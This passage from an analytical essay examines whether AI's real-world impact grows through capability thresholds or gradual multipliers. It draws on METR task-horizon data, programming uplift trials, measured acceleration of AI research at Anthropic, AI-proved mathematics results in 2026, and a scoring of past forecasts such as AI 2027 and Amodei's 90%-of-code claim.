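In other fields, METR found horizons growing at similar rates but from different starting points. It expects horizons for economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so an agent could manage week-long jobs in one kind of work but only jobs of a few minutes in another.

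Another problem is the small number of long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, people had completed only five of the 31 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. Its central estimate of Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes, with an error range from 170 to 729. A few tasks can change such estimates a lot. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over seven. When METR asked, Anthropic said it hadn't trained the model on those tasks.

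There were six public tasks that Opus 4.5 didn't always pass. The next model still failed one completely, but it went from 0% to 100% on another and from 0% to 83% on a third, and it made large gains on the remaining three. An average over 228 tasks hides such jumps. But six tasks are too few to show how common the jumps are, especially since they were selected because the older model had trouble with them.

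The human timings are uncertain too. METR estimates that correcting errors in them might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, because the tasks that look longest are probably overestimates. But ErnestScribbler (2026) points out in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that METR averages only the people who succeeded, and that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. Every variation in this reanalysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so the pace of growth seems more reliable than the horizon on any given date. The doubling time still depends on the tasks, as its change from 165 days to 131 showed.

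Lewis's objection that competence has no agreed scale also applies to hours of human work. Going from one minute to two is one doubling, and so is going from 20 hours to 40, but nobody knows whether they are equally large gains in competence. In answer to a related question, METR says that an exponential curve fits its data much better than a straight line does. That describes growth in hours and doesn't show how much competence an extra hour represents.

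### What the two records look like together

In the roughly eight months to mid-2026, the best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows nearly fivefold in that time. Accepted work grew about as fast as the horizon, or slightly faster, as the multiplier explanation predicts. But the lower end of an S-shaped curve also looks like this, and the better tools make the comparison less exact. The automation rate can't keep doubling for long, because a third doubling from 15.8% would take it past 100%.

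If the amount of work that clients accept suddenly started growing much faster while task horizons kept growing smoothly, that would favour the threshold explanation. Ord's model shows how this could happen, for example if all jobs took 40 hours and were equally hard, and the horizon doubled every 3.6 months.

| 50% horizon | Chance of completing a 40-hour job |
|---|---|
| 5 hours | 0.4% |
| 10 hours | 6% |
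| 20 hours | 25% |
| 40 hours | 50% |
| 80 hours | 71% |
| 160 hours | 84% |

In 11 months, the agent goes from almost never completing the job to completing it half the time, even though its horizon has grown no faster than usual. A client who needs 99% reliability would not benefit until much later, and could then stop checking the work altogether.

This mechanism can't produce a bend in the Remote Labor Index as long as success there doesn't depend on project length. A bend would need some other cause, such as a skill that many of the projects require. The ability to operate graphical programs and notice faults in one's own work is a good candidate, since both the agents and the AI judge were bad at it. If a model acquired this skill and its score rose from 16% to 60% in one release, with the same tools, that would be strong evidence for a threshold. Gains of a few points per release,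 spread over many kinds of project, would favour the multiplier.

The too-early explanation fits these results badly. In the freelance test, the judges had no insurer, union or old computer system to worry about, and they still rejected five projects out of six. Epoch is about as willing and able to use AI as any employer, and its tests had the same result. So the problem with most of this work was quality. The explanation could still apply to the one project in six that the judges accepted, because clients need time and experience to learn which jobs an agent will do well.

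Epoch's experience with one task fits a threshold better. Once Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, Epoch quickly automated part of that step in its daily work. It also removed the task from the test. But if Epoch removes every task that AI masters, the average score could stay at 65% while AI takes over most of the organisation's work. To detect a bend, Epoch would also have to count the tasks it has removed.

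## Has a new model ever made AI's real-world impact jump?

If competence has a threshold, there should be at least one field where a new model made AI far more useful within a few months while little else changed. AI's effects have grown fastest in programming, AI research and mathematics, so these are the best places to look. In all three, better models arrived while companies were also running more copies and more people were starting to use the tools.

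### Progress measured in years

AI Impacts searched the history of technology for sudden jumps. It expresses the size of a discontinuity as the number of years of earlier progress that came at once:

size in years = (new value − value expected from the old trend) / (yearly gain on the old trend).

Suppose the record for the longest bridge has been growing by five metres a year, and a new bridge beats the expected record by 600 metres. That bridge is a 120-year discontinuity. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that AI Impacts examined 37 technological trends and found ten events that each clearly brought more than a century of progress. Some trends cover hundreds of years, and the group was looking for abrupt cases, so jumps this large are probably even rarer in technology as a whole.

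A large discontinuity doesn't have to matter much. According to AI Impacts (2015), argon flashes, a very bright artificial light, increased light intensity by as much as about 1,000 years of earlier progress, but few people's lives changed because of them. Whether a jump appears also depends on how often one measures. AI Impacts counted books at intervals of 50 or 100 years and found four jumps worth more than a century of earlier progress. At such long intervals, a steep climb looks the same as a jump.

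It makes more sense to compare a jump in AI with what the next year of ordinary progress would have brought than with a century's worth. The task horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, so a century at that pace would bring about 333 doublings and a horizon far longer than the age of the universe.

### Programmers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed the tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. A second trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026).

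| Trial | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Later trial, original programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Later trial, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

In the first trial, a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. In the second trial, such a task took returning programmers 82 minutes with AI. The uncertainty intervals are wide, and neither of the later results rules out a slowdown.

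METR thinks the true gain was larger, because the programmers who expected the most from AI avoided the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that would take him 20 hours alone but two with AI. Another finished none of the tasks on which METR had barred AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made people less willing to work without AI. Some programmers ran several agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

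Even a perfect version of this trial couldn't show why AI had become more helpful. The models were better, but the programmers had also had more practice with them and had moved to agents that could work by themselves. The change from slower to faster work isn't evidence of a threshold either, because gradual improvement could produce it, just as gradual growth can bring a business its first profit.

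METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids most of these problems. Everyone in this pilot used AI and had the same task, which was to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model. METR randomly assigned people to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

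Assignment was random, so practice and willingness to use AI should be about the same in both groups, and nobody had time to reorganise a firm. The difference therefore comes from the model. This is close to the earlier proposed test of a better model, but it didn't hold spending equal. METR counted active human time, so the Fable 5 group could have gained partly by letting the model work longer unattended, which would use more computing.

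A gain of 1.8 times from one model to a later one is large, but much smaller than the many-fold rise that would count against the multiplier explanation. On the Remote Labor Index, the same change of model nearly quadrupled the share of freelance projects completed acceptably, although Fable 5 also had better tools there. The difference is roughly what one would expect if the value of a better model depends on whether a person is steering it. A programmer can fix a weak model's work, so a stronger model only saves time. In the freelance test, nobody fixed the work, and a small fault could make the whole project unacceptable.

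The pilot tested only one task, making a script faster, and its results were unusually easy to check because anyone can time a script. A person also stayed in charge throughout, so the pilot can't detect a threshold at which the person is no longer needed.

### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* covers a longer period and reports that the amount of code each of the company's engineers contributed was flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started to run code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

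Both changes coincided with models gaining a new ability, as the threshold explanation would predict. But the amount of code started growing faster, rather than jumping when a model came out. It kept growing for several quarters, while the engineers learned to direct agents and the models kept improving.

Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is code quality. METR found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a popular benchmark's automatic tests. But Thomas Kwa of METR argued that, under standard economic assumptions, the increase still implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers at Anthropic more than twice as productive.

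People also choose different work when they have an agent. An engineer may ask for ten small tools that she would never have written by hand. She gets them perhaps 20 times faster than by hand, but if they weren't worth writing that way, the gain in value is small. For this reason METR (2026) asked technical workers separately about the speed and value of their work. The 349 respondents reported a median gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times, but METR gives reasons to doubt that the gain is so large. People's own estimates had already proved unreliable in the first trial.

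The results look more dramatic on one internal Anthropic test, in which each new model has to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose from 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. An improvement that large can make it worthwhile for a firm to delegate such tasks. But the first and last figures alone are not enough to tell whether most of the gain came from one model or was spread across several.

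Use of coding agents also spread over the same months. According to Anthropic, the share of projects with coding-agent activity on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, more than doubled after late 2025. So all three factors rose together in programming, and the only experiment that isolates the model's effect gives a factor of 1.8.

### How fast Anthropic improves its models

AI research is a special case because better models can help make still better ones. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic and tried to find out whether this feedback had begun. They examined the scores of released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about fifteen employees.

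METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' are. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

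Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster. METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic.

By the AI Impacts measure, the index stands 0.9 years ahead of the old trend after a year at 1.9 times the old rate. The lead is 0.1 years on METR's lowest estimate, 1.9 years on its highest, and about five months on the estimate for all developers. A gain of 0.9 years from a single model would have been a clear discontinuity by AI's standards, but this lead built up over twelve months.

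Because companies release models at intervals, smooth progress can look like a series of jumps in public data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single step at Mythos, with the same rate of progress before and after it. With the scores of Anthropic's internal models included, the data show a steady acceleration instead. Anyone searching for a threshold in public data has to allow for the effect of release timing.

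### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR's reasons for the 80% figure are among the parts that Anthropic removed.

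If the guess is right, AI must have sped up the researchers' own work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much. She is on METR's staff but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. Let the yearly gain from methods be *m* and the gain from compute be *k*. To double the total while *k* stays the same, methods have to contribute 2*m* + *k*, which is

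2 + *k*/*m*

times what they did before. That is 2.5 if methods used to contribute twice as much as compute, and 3 if they contributed equally.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the pace of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and tripling the pace takes nine times the labour. She gives a range of four to nine times to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up, then raises this to about ten because easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic's staff informally reported a gain of about twelve times.

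On these figures, ten times the labour yields twice the progress, an exponent of about 0.3 (10^0.3 ≈ 2). This is what we would expect under the multiplier explanation, in which a large gain in AI's usefulness to each researcher produces only a moderate gain in results because experiments still take computing and time. The figure depends on Cotra's assumptions, though, and a different weight for experiments would change it a lot. She compares each researcher to someone who lives through ten days for every day that passes outside. She warns against picturing a team of ten instead, because a team wastes much of its effort on coordination.

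Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, describes each link in the same loop in *Updates from METR report* (2026): better models supply more research labour, which adds to the total research effort, which in turn produces better models.

He changed his view most on the link from models to labour, which was much stronger than he had thought. A moderate rise on the capability index had brought a big rise in useful labour. He thinks the report also rules out the strictest view of the link from labour to effort, held by some economists, that progress can go no faster than its scarcest input, because progress had doubled without faster growth in compute. A shortage of compute could still limit progress later. His estimate of the link from effort to better models rose only a little. Part of the recent progress came from reinforcement learning, in which developers train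 a model by rewarding success, and which yielded gains more easily than expected.

Davidson's estimate of the first link is the closest thing to evidence for a threshold in AI research. If a moderate gain in competence multiplied useful labour several times, *v*(*c*) was steep over that range. But nobody measured the labour directly. Davidson infers it largely from the acceleration, and he points out that anyone who doubts AI's part in the acceleration should attribute more of it to research having become easier. Calling the gain moderate also assumes that the index is a fair scale of competence, which Lewis denies.

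METR's published findings also can't separate the effect of better models from the effect of more copies. Mowshowitz quotes Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies put 10,000 times as much compute into using their models as ordinary customers do. A company that gave each researcher many more agents would speed up its research to some extent even if the model stayed the same. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but that doesn't include the compute used to run models.

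In September, Anthropic's internal measures hadn't shown the doubling of its pace that it had set as its test. By early November, it was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" that test. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning level in July. These dates differ partly because the threshold is a point on a gradual curve, and crossing it need not make anything happen.

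The threshold that matters more for power is the point at which AI research could continue without human researchers. According to METR, AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people. METR (2026) also tested Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it substantially more capable than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

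### 372 results in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 372 results on open mathematical problems. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) called that day one of the biggest in the history of mathematics. The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems no fast method can do even slightly better than the standard approximations. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had long worked on the conjecture, said the proof used a completely new and bizarre construction.

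In November, Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, used the company's models to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. The proof runs to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a proof checker, according to *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026). Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI both published proofs that VP and VNP are different. The question of whether they differ is a simpler relative of the P versus NP problem (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

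AI's progress in mathematics looks more like a jump than anything in programming or AI research. In October 2025, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems so obscure that hardly anyone had worked on them (Binder, 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse*). Thirteen months later, the Riemann hypothesis was settled.

Several steps came in between, however. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. On August 1, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented ten further results on long-standing problems. Even the Riemann hypothesis, the claim that certain numbers (the nontrivial zeros of a function) all lie on one line, was proved in stages. Mathematicians had long known that none of these numbers is more than 1/2 away from the line, and AI had lowered this bound to 3/8 before the full proof.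 Progress in 2026 would look like a sudden jump on a yearly chart, but like a very steep rise on a monthly one.

The jump's size in years is uncertain because there is no agreed measure of earlier progress. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the October results cover 90 of the 500 most important open problems, as ranked by AI systems. To use invented rates, if mathematicians had been settling five of these a year, the release was worth 18 years of progress. At one every two years, it was worth 180 and belongs with AI Impacts' largest cases. Binder is trying to weight problems by importance because a simple count gives the Riemann hypothesis the same weight as an obscure puzzle.

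### Better models or more attempts?

The threshold explanation is that the models became good enough at long arguments to finish proofs that earlier ones could only begin. The rival explanation is that proofs can be checked, so a company can run thousands of copies that each have a small chance of success, discard the failures and publish the rest.

Good evidence supports the second reading. According to Leech and colleagues, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems, so the model failed on more than 90% of them. Lean could confirm many of the successes, and 42% of the published results came with a complete Lean certificate. *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines* quotes the mathematician Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the model's output on the Erdős conjecture and attributed its success to "superhuman levels of patience" and a knowledge of many existing techniques. Most people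 who had tried the problem believed the conjecture and looked for a proof, whereas the model kept looking for a counterexample.

An older model may have been capable of producing that result. *But Dumbo could already fly?* describes how the mathematician Xiao Ma got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use, to reproduce it. He had the advantage of already knowing that the conjecture was false. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many prompts the original result took.

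The October results fit this reading less well. OpenAI told Dent that most came from one prompt to one agent (*OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, 2026). Leech and colleagues estimate that each result took, on average, as much computing as about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, very roughly $100 to $1,000. That is too little to run thousands of agents on one problem. Only 78 of the 372 results were counterexamples, which patient search is best at finding, and the rest were mostly general proofs. So OpenAI seems to have spread copies of its model across many problems instead of concentrating them on a few.

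A comparison with August gives a rough idea of how much each factor contributed. The number of problems behind the August results is hearsay passed on by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's social media account.

| | August 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems tried | about 500 | about 4,000 |
| Results published | 10 | 372 |
| Success rate | 2% | 9.3% |

Published results grew 37-fold in just over two months. OpenAI tried eight times as many problems, and its success rate was about 4.7 times as high (8 × 4.7 is about 37). If the hearsay is right, more attempts contributed somewhat more to the growth than the higher success rate did.

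The success rates aren't strictly comparable. OpenAI may have chosen harder or easier problems the second time, and Leech and colleagues mention an earlier announcement with a rate of 45%. The October count also includes partial results, and only 63% of the problems were fully solved. It also isn't clear how much the model had changed. The August results came from an internal version of Astra, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes the October results only to "an internal frontier model".

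Even so, running 4,000 copies of a 2024 model on the same problems would almost certainly have produced nothing of this kind. At a success rate of one in 100,000, OpenAI could have expected 0.04 results from its 4,000 problems, too few for anyone to think the attempt worthwhile. At 2% it could have expected 80, and at the actual rate of 9.3% it got 372. Somewhere between the lowest and highest of these rates, trying every well-known problem became sensible. Copies therefore did become more useful as models became more competent, as the threshold explanation predicts, but the threshold was this low because only occasional success was needed.

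Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes a result that is harder to attribute to persistence. On November 24, OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work of multiplying two tables of numbers grows with their size, is exactly 9/4. The proof had to show that no method can do better, which Aaronson had expected to be not much easier than P versus NP. The two VP and VNP proofs are also some evidence against persistence as the explanation. If they were lucky finds among thousands of attempts, two companies would be unlikely to make them on the same day. More probably, both companies' models had become able to do it by then, though OpenAI published second and may have been prompted by its rival's announcement.

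OpenAI could test which reading is right by giving the same 4,000 problems to the best model of early 2026, once with the same computing budget and once with ten times as much. If the old model solved 200 of them, the jump came mostly from OpenAI's decision to try the problems. If it solved only three even with the larger budget, the new model had crossed a threshold in ability. The available hints are mixed. Scientific American reported before the October release that models in the second round of First Proof, a test by leading mathematicians, were useful but deeply flawed assistants. In the pilot round in February, companies' internal efforts had done far better than their public models, so the public models' results understated what was possible.

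A proof is finished once it is correct, mathematicians have a way to check it, and no client has to reorganise before using it. Because mathematics has a checker and doesn't depend on slow adoption, its jump can't show whether other fields are held back by slow adoption or by the lack of a checker. The freelance projects help separate the two explanations, since agents failed most of them even though slow adoption played no part.

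### Why national statistics would miss it

The autumn's mathematical results will barely affect any country's measured output. National accountants value research that nobody sells at what it cost to produce. At $1,000 an attempt, all 4,000 attempts would be recorded as $4 million, even if every one had failed. Many of the results also have no practical use yet. One is a way to multiply whole numbers faster than any earlier method, which broke a barrier that had stood since the 1960s. But the improvement is tiny, with an exponent that Aaronson jokingly puts at about 0.9999999999999.

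A jump in a commercial field would be only slightly easier to see. Suppose programming makes up 2% of an economy, and a new model lets every programmer work 1.8 times as fast, as in METR's pilot. The same programs then take 56% of the time, which frees labour worth 0.9% of output. If firms take three years to adopt the model and move those people to other work, annual growth is about 0.3 percentage points higher during those years, which would be too small to distinguish from the usual swings in productivity growth.

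The statistics could even show a decline. If competition passed the whole saving on to customers, and they bought no more software than before, spending on programming would fall by 44%. Unless statisticians noticed that the price of a given program had fallen by the same amount, they would record a shrinking industry when it had become almost twice as productive. Much programming is also done inside banks, shops and factories that don't sell software, so there is no price to observe.

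## How have predictions of rapid impact from cheap, fast models fared?

Anyone who forecasts when AI will change the economy sides with one of the three explanations, usually without saying so. For example, someone who expects cheap copies of today's model to transform offices next year must think the model is already competent enough, while someone who expects the change to require a future model must think it isn't. The accuracy of past forecasts is therefore some evidence for or against the explanations.

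A forecast counts here only if it had a date and an outcome that others could check. The scores reflect what had happened by early December 2026. A forecast whose date hasn't come stays open, however unlikely it looks. It also matters whether the forecaster expected the change to come from low price and speed, greater competence, or wider adoption.

### A loop around GPT-4

The prediction that relied most on price and speed came with Auto-GPT, which the game developer Toran Bruce Richards published in the spring of 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The program ran GPT-4 in a loop. The user typed in a goal, and the model listed the steps, carried out the first with a web search or a file, read the result and decided what to do next. Tens of thousands of programmers bookmarked the project within weeks, and people asked it and its imitators to do market research, build websites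 and start businesses. Many of them thought GPT-4 was already clever enough to work alone and only needed the loop.

Hardly any of the enthusiasts gave a date, so their predictions are hard to score, but the agents clearly fell short. They repeated steps, lost track of their goals and ran up bills, and no notable business came of them. Compounding errors would explain much of this.

The enthusiasts were right that the software around a model matters. Situational Awareness' *From GPT-4 to AGI* reports that the success rate on a set of METR agent tasks rose from 5% with GPT-4's base model alone to 20% with the version OpenAI released, and to nearly 40% by mid-2024 with better training and tools. But agents that many firms would pay for arrived only about two years after Auto-GPT, with models trained to act as agents.

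### Exposure to AI

Two estimates from March 2023 became famous as forecasts of job losses. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues counted a task as "exposed" if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it takes without making the result worse. They estimated that about 80% of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and about 19% had at least half. Economists at Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could do up to a quarter of current work, and that the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs was exposed to automation.

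Exposure is a judgement about what the technology could do, and Eloundou and her colleagues expressly declined to predict how fast firms would adopt it. Under the rules above, the exposure figures therefore can't be right or wrong about speed. A person also still does the task when AI halves the time it takes. For comparison, people used AI for about 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, when most forecasters had expected 4%, according to *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), which scores 18 months of predictions, including Todd's own.

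Goldman Sachs expected AI to raise world output by 7% over ten years, and to add about 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth for a decade once adoption was widespread. It is too early to judge this forecast. Judging it will be hard even in 2033, because the start date depends on what counts as widespread adoption.

### The remote worker, the workforce and the 90%

In *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 AI would be able to do essentially all jobs that people can do remotely. He imagined a "drop-in remote worker" that would join a firm, learn how it operates as any new employee does, and work independently for weeks to finish a project. He based his forecast on competence. He thought GPT-4 lacked the ability to absorb a firm's background knowledge, think about one problem for a long time, and use a computer as people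 do.

Agents have since made great progress on the second and third. They operate browsers and desktop programs, and the best can finish some tasks that would take a person a week. The first is still largely missing if Patel is right about learning on the job, and none of the models Epoch AI tried on its own work in November met the standard for an employee. The forecast has a year left and could still come true. Aschenbrenner also sketched a scenario in which a single company reached $100 billion a year in AI revenue by about mid-2026. By Todd's figures, Anthropic was at around $65 billion a year in September, so Aschenbrenner was off by less than a factor of two.

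Unusually, Aschenbrenner also predicted how abrupt the change would be. He argued that firms must do a lot of work to adapt models that fall short of a full remote worker, but hardly any to use one that meets that standard. He therefore expected the better model to arrive while firms were still adapting to the weaker ones, making the jump in economic value "somewhat discontinuous". His account combines a threshold with slow adoption. If he is right, the slow adoption of today's models is weak evidence of how fast firms will adopt their successors.

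In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a nearer-term prediction in *Reflections* (Altman, 2025), writing that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and materially change what companies produce. The "may" means the prediction can't strictly fail, but it can still be compared with what happened. General-purpose agents struggled to find users in 2025. Coding agents did better, and Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September, but that is a tiny fraction of what the world's programmers are paid. The prediction came true in software in 2026, but it has not yet come true in most other industries.

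In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. Nobody measures the share of all code that AI writes. The best public substitute is the share of pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) on GitHub that began with an agent's draft. It was 17% in March 2026 and just over 40% in September, according to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). This measure misses code that programmers write with an AI's suggestions, but the share was still far below 90% a year after the deadline. The prediction was wrong for programmers as a whole, though Amodei said in October 2025 that it had already come true within Anthropic and at some of its customers.

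Todd finds that such statements have been only a little too optimistic, and that things AI executives expected in six months mostly took six to 18 months. The 90% forecast fails even by that standard. Amodei told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, give or take a year or two. That margin is wide, because task horizons now grow about a hundredfold in two years.

In a less often quoted remark from the same talk, Amodei said he thought AI would make programmers more productive instead of replacing them, as long as they still had to specify what they wanted and judge whether a design was sound. That part of his forecast fits the evidence from programming well.

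### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025. In it, a leading company automates its programming early in 2027, which speeds up AI research enough to produce superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario includes many numerical predictions, so it is easier to check against events than almost any rival.

| | *AI 2027* | What happened |
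|---|---|---|
| Best score on a test of fixing software, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| First company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, September 2026 | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put progress at about 65% of the predicted pace as of February. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised this to about 75%. The grade depends a good deal on the averaging method. In February, the mean of the individual predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%, but the graders averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. Their score for task horizons could be 104% or 66%, because their originally published graph contained an error and didn't match their model.

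The prediction closest to real impact, how much AI would speed up AI research, looked much worse. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the forecasters' own estimate, the speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted, and added that the 65% came mainly from things like test scores and data centres. After METR reported on its visit to Anthropic, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was now making progress there 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, five months ahead of the scenario. In their most aggressive model, not yet three months old, the chance of that happening by November had been less than 4%.

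Some of the reversal must be real acceleration, but some could be measurement error, because the earlier estimate relied on thin evidence and METR's own range was wide. FutureSearch (2026) tracked three of the forecasters, who all pushed back their expected date for superhuman coding during 2025, and two of them moved it earlier again in early 2026. By November, everyone who wrote the update expected an AI in 2027 that a company would rather have than its entire human research staff. Forecasts that move by years within months are a poor guide to which explanation is right, although they show how much one good measurement can matter.

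### The sceptics by the same rules

Arjun Ramani and Zhengdong Wang's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* (The Gradient, 2023) is the most careful of the sceptical essays. It defines transformative AI by its effect on growth. Trend growth in output per person in the world's leading economy has never exceeded 3% a year, and Ramani and Wang argue that AI probably won't change this, because the tasks it can't do will hold back the rest. In their example, AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, and the economy perhaps doubles.

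That forecast has held so far, but the essay's technical warnings have been less accurate. It cited one estimate that good training text might run out by 2026, and another that using ten times the computing of the largest models would be impractical. OpenAI has since trained GPT-4.5 with roughly ten times GPT-4's computing, by outside estimates, and developers have found new gains in reinforcement learning. The essay also quoted a verdict that the industry had "comprehensively failed" to build AI drivers, which Waymo's driverless fleet has refuted.

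In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Five years later, in 2021, job postings for radiologists reached a record high.

In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, also from early 2023, Dourado examined housing, energy, transport and health care and found that the main obstacle in each was legal or political. A builder with a better model still needs a permit, for example. Unless politicians removed such obstacles, he expected AI to be used everywhere without showing up in the productivity statistics. He also doubted that a model trained to predict the average next word could ever produce work far above the average, and models' work in mathematics in 2026 has proved him wrong on that point. Dourado suspected he might be making this kind of mistake. As a teenager he tried an early online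 video at about one frame a second and decided that the technology would never work. He writes that he was wrong about that, but would have been right to say that online video would add nothing meaningful to economic growth.

His economic claim is hard to judge. US productivity has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, faster than in the 2010s, according to the Economic Innovation Group. But the faster growth began when spending on AI was still small, so AI can't be the only thing that started it.

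The economist Daron Acemoglu gave the best-known sceptical number in 2024: AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by at most 0.66% in ten years. He multiplied three estimates. About 20% of work, by value, was exposed to AI. About 23% of that would be worth automating within the decade, and doing so would cut the cost of those tasks by about 14%:

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.66%.

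The first figure builds on the exposure study. The second comes from the research on visual tasks that Brookings summarised, and it assumes that each firm pays to adapt a system to its own needs. The same research found that if a provider sold one system to a whole industry, up to 88% of the work would be worth automating. With that figure, Acemoglu's total rises to 2.5%. Nearly all of the increase comes from the value of copying, which his estimate mostly leaves out. His figure for cost savings, which came from trials of early chatbots, also looks low. But his forecast still has eight of its ten years to run, and the statistics so far are consistent with it.

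Sceptics' worst predictions have been about what models couldn't do. In 2022 the AI researcher Yann LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" wouldn't be able to reason about ordinary physical interactions. A year later, GPT-4 could handle the kind of example he gave. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had never lost a public bet, wagered that no AI would get an A on his midterm exams by 2029. GPT-4 got one within about two months. Even specialists made such errors. In December 2024 the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium problems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, until about 2054.

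| Forecast | What it mainly rested on | Score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: remote worker by 2027 | Competence | Open |
| Altman: agents change companies' output in 2025 | Competence | About a year late, and mostly in software |
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 | Competence | Wrong for programmers as a whole |
| *AI 2027*: its numerical predictions | Competence | About three quarters of the predicted pace by July |
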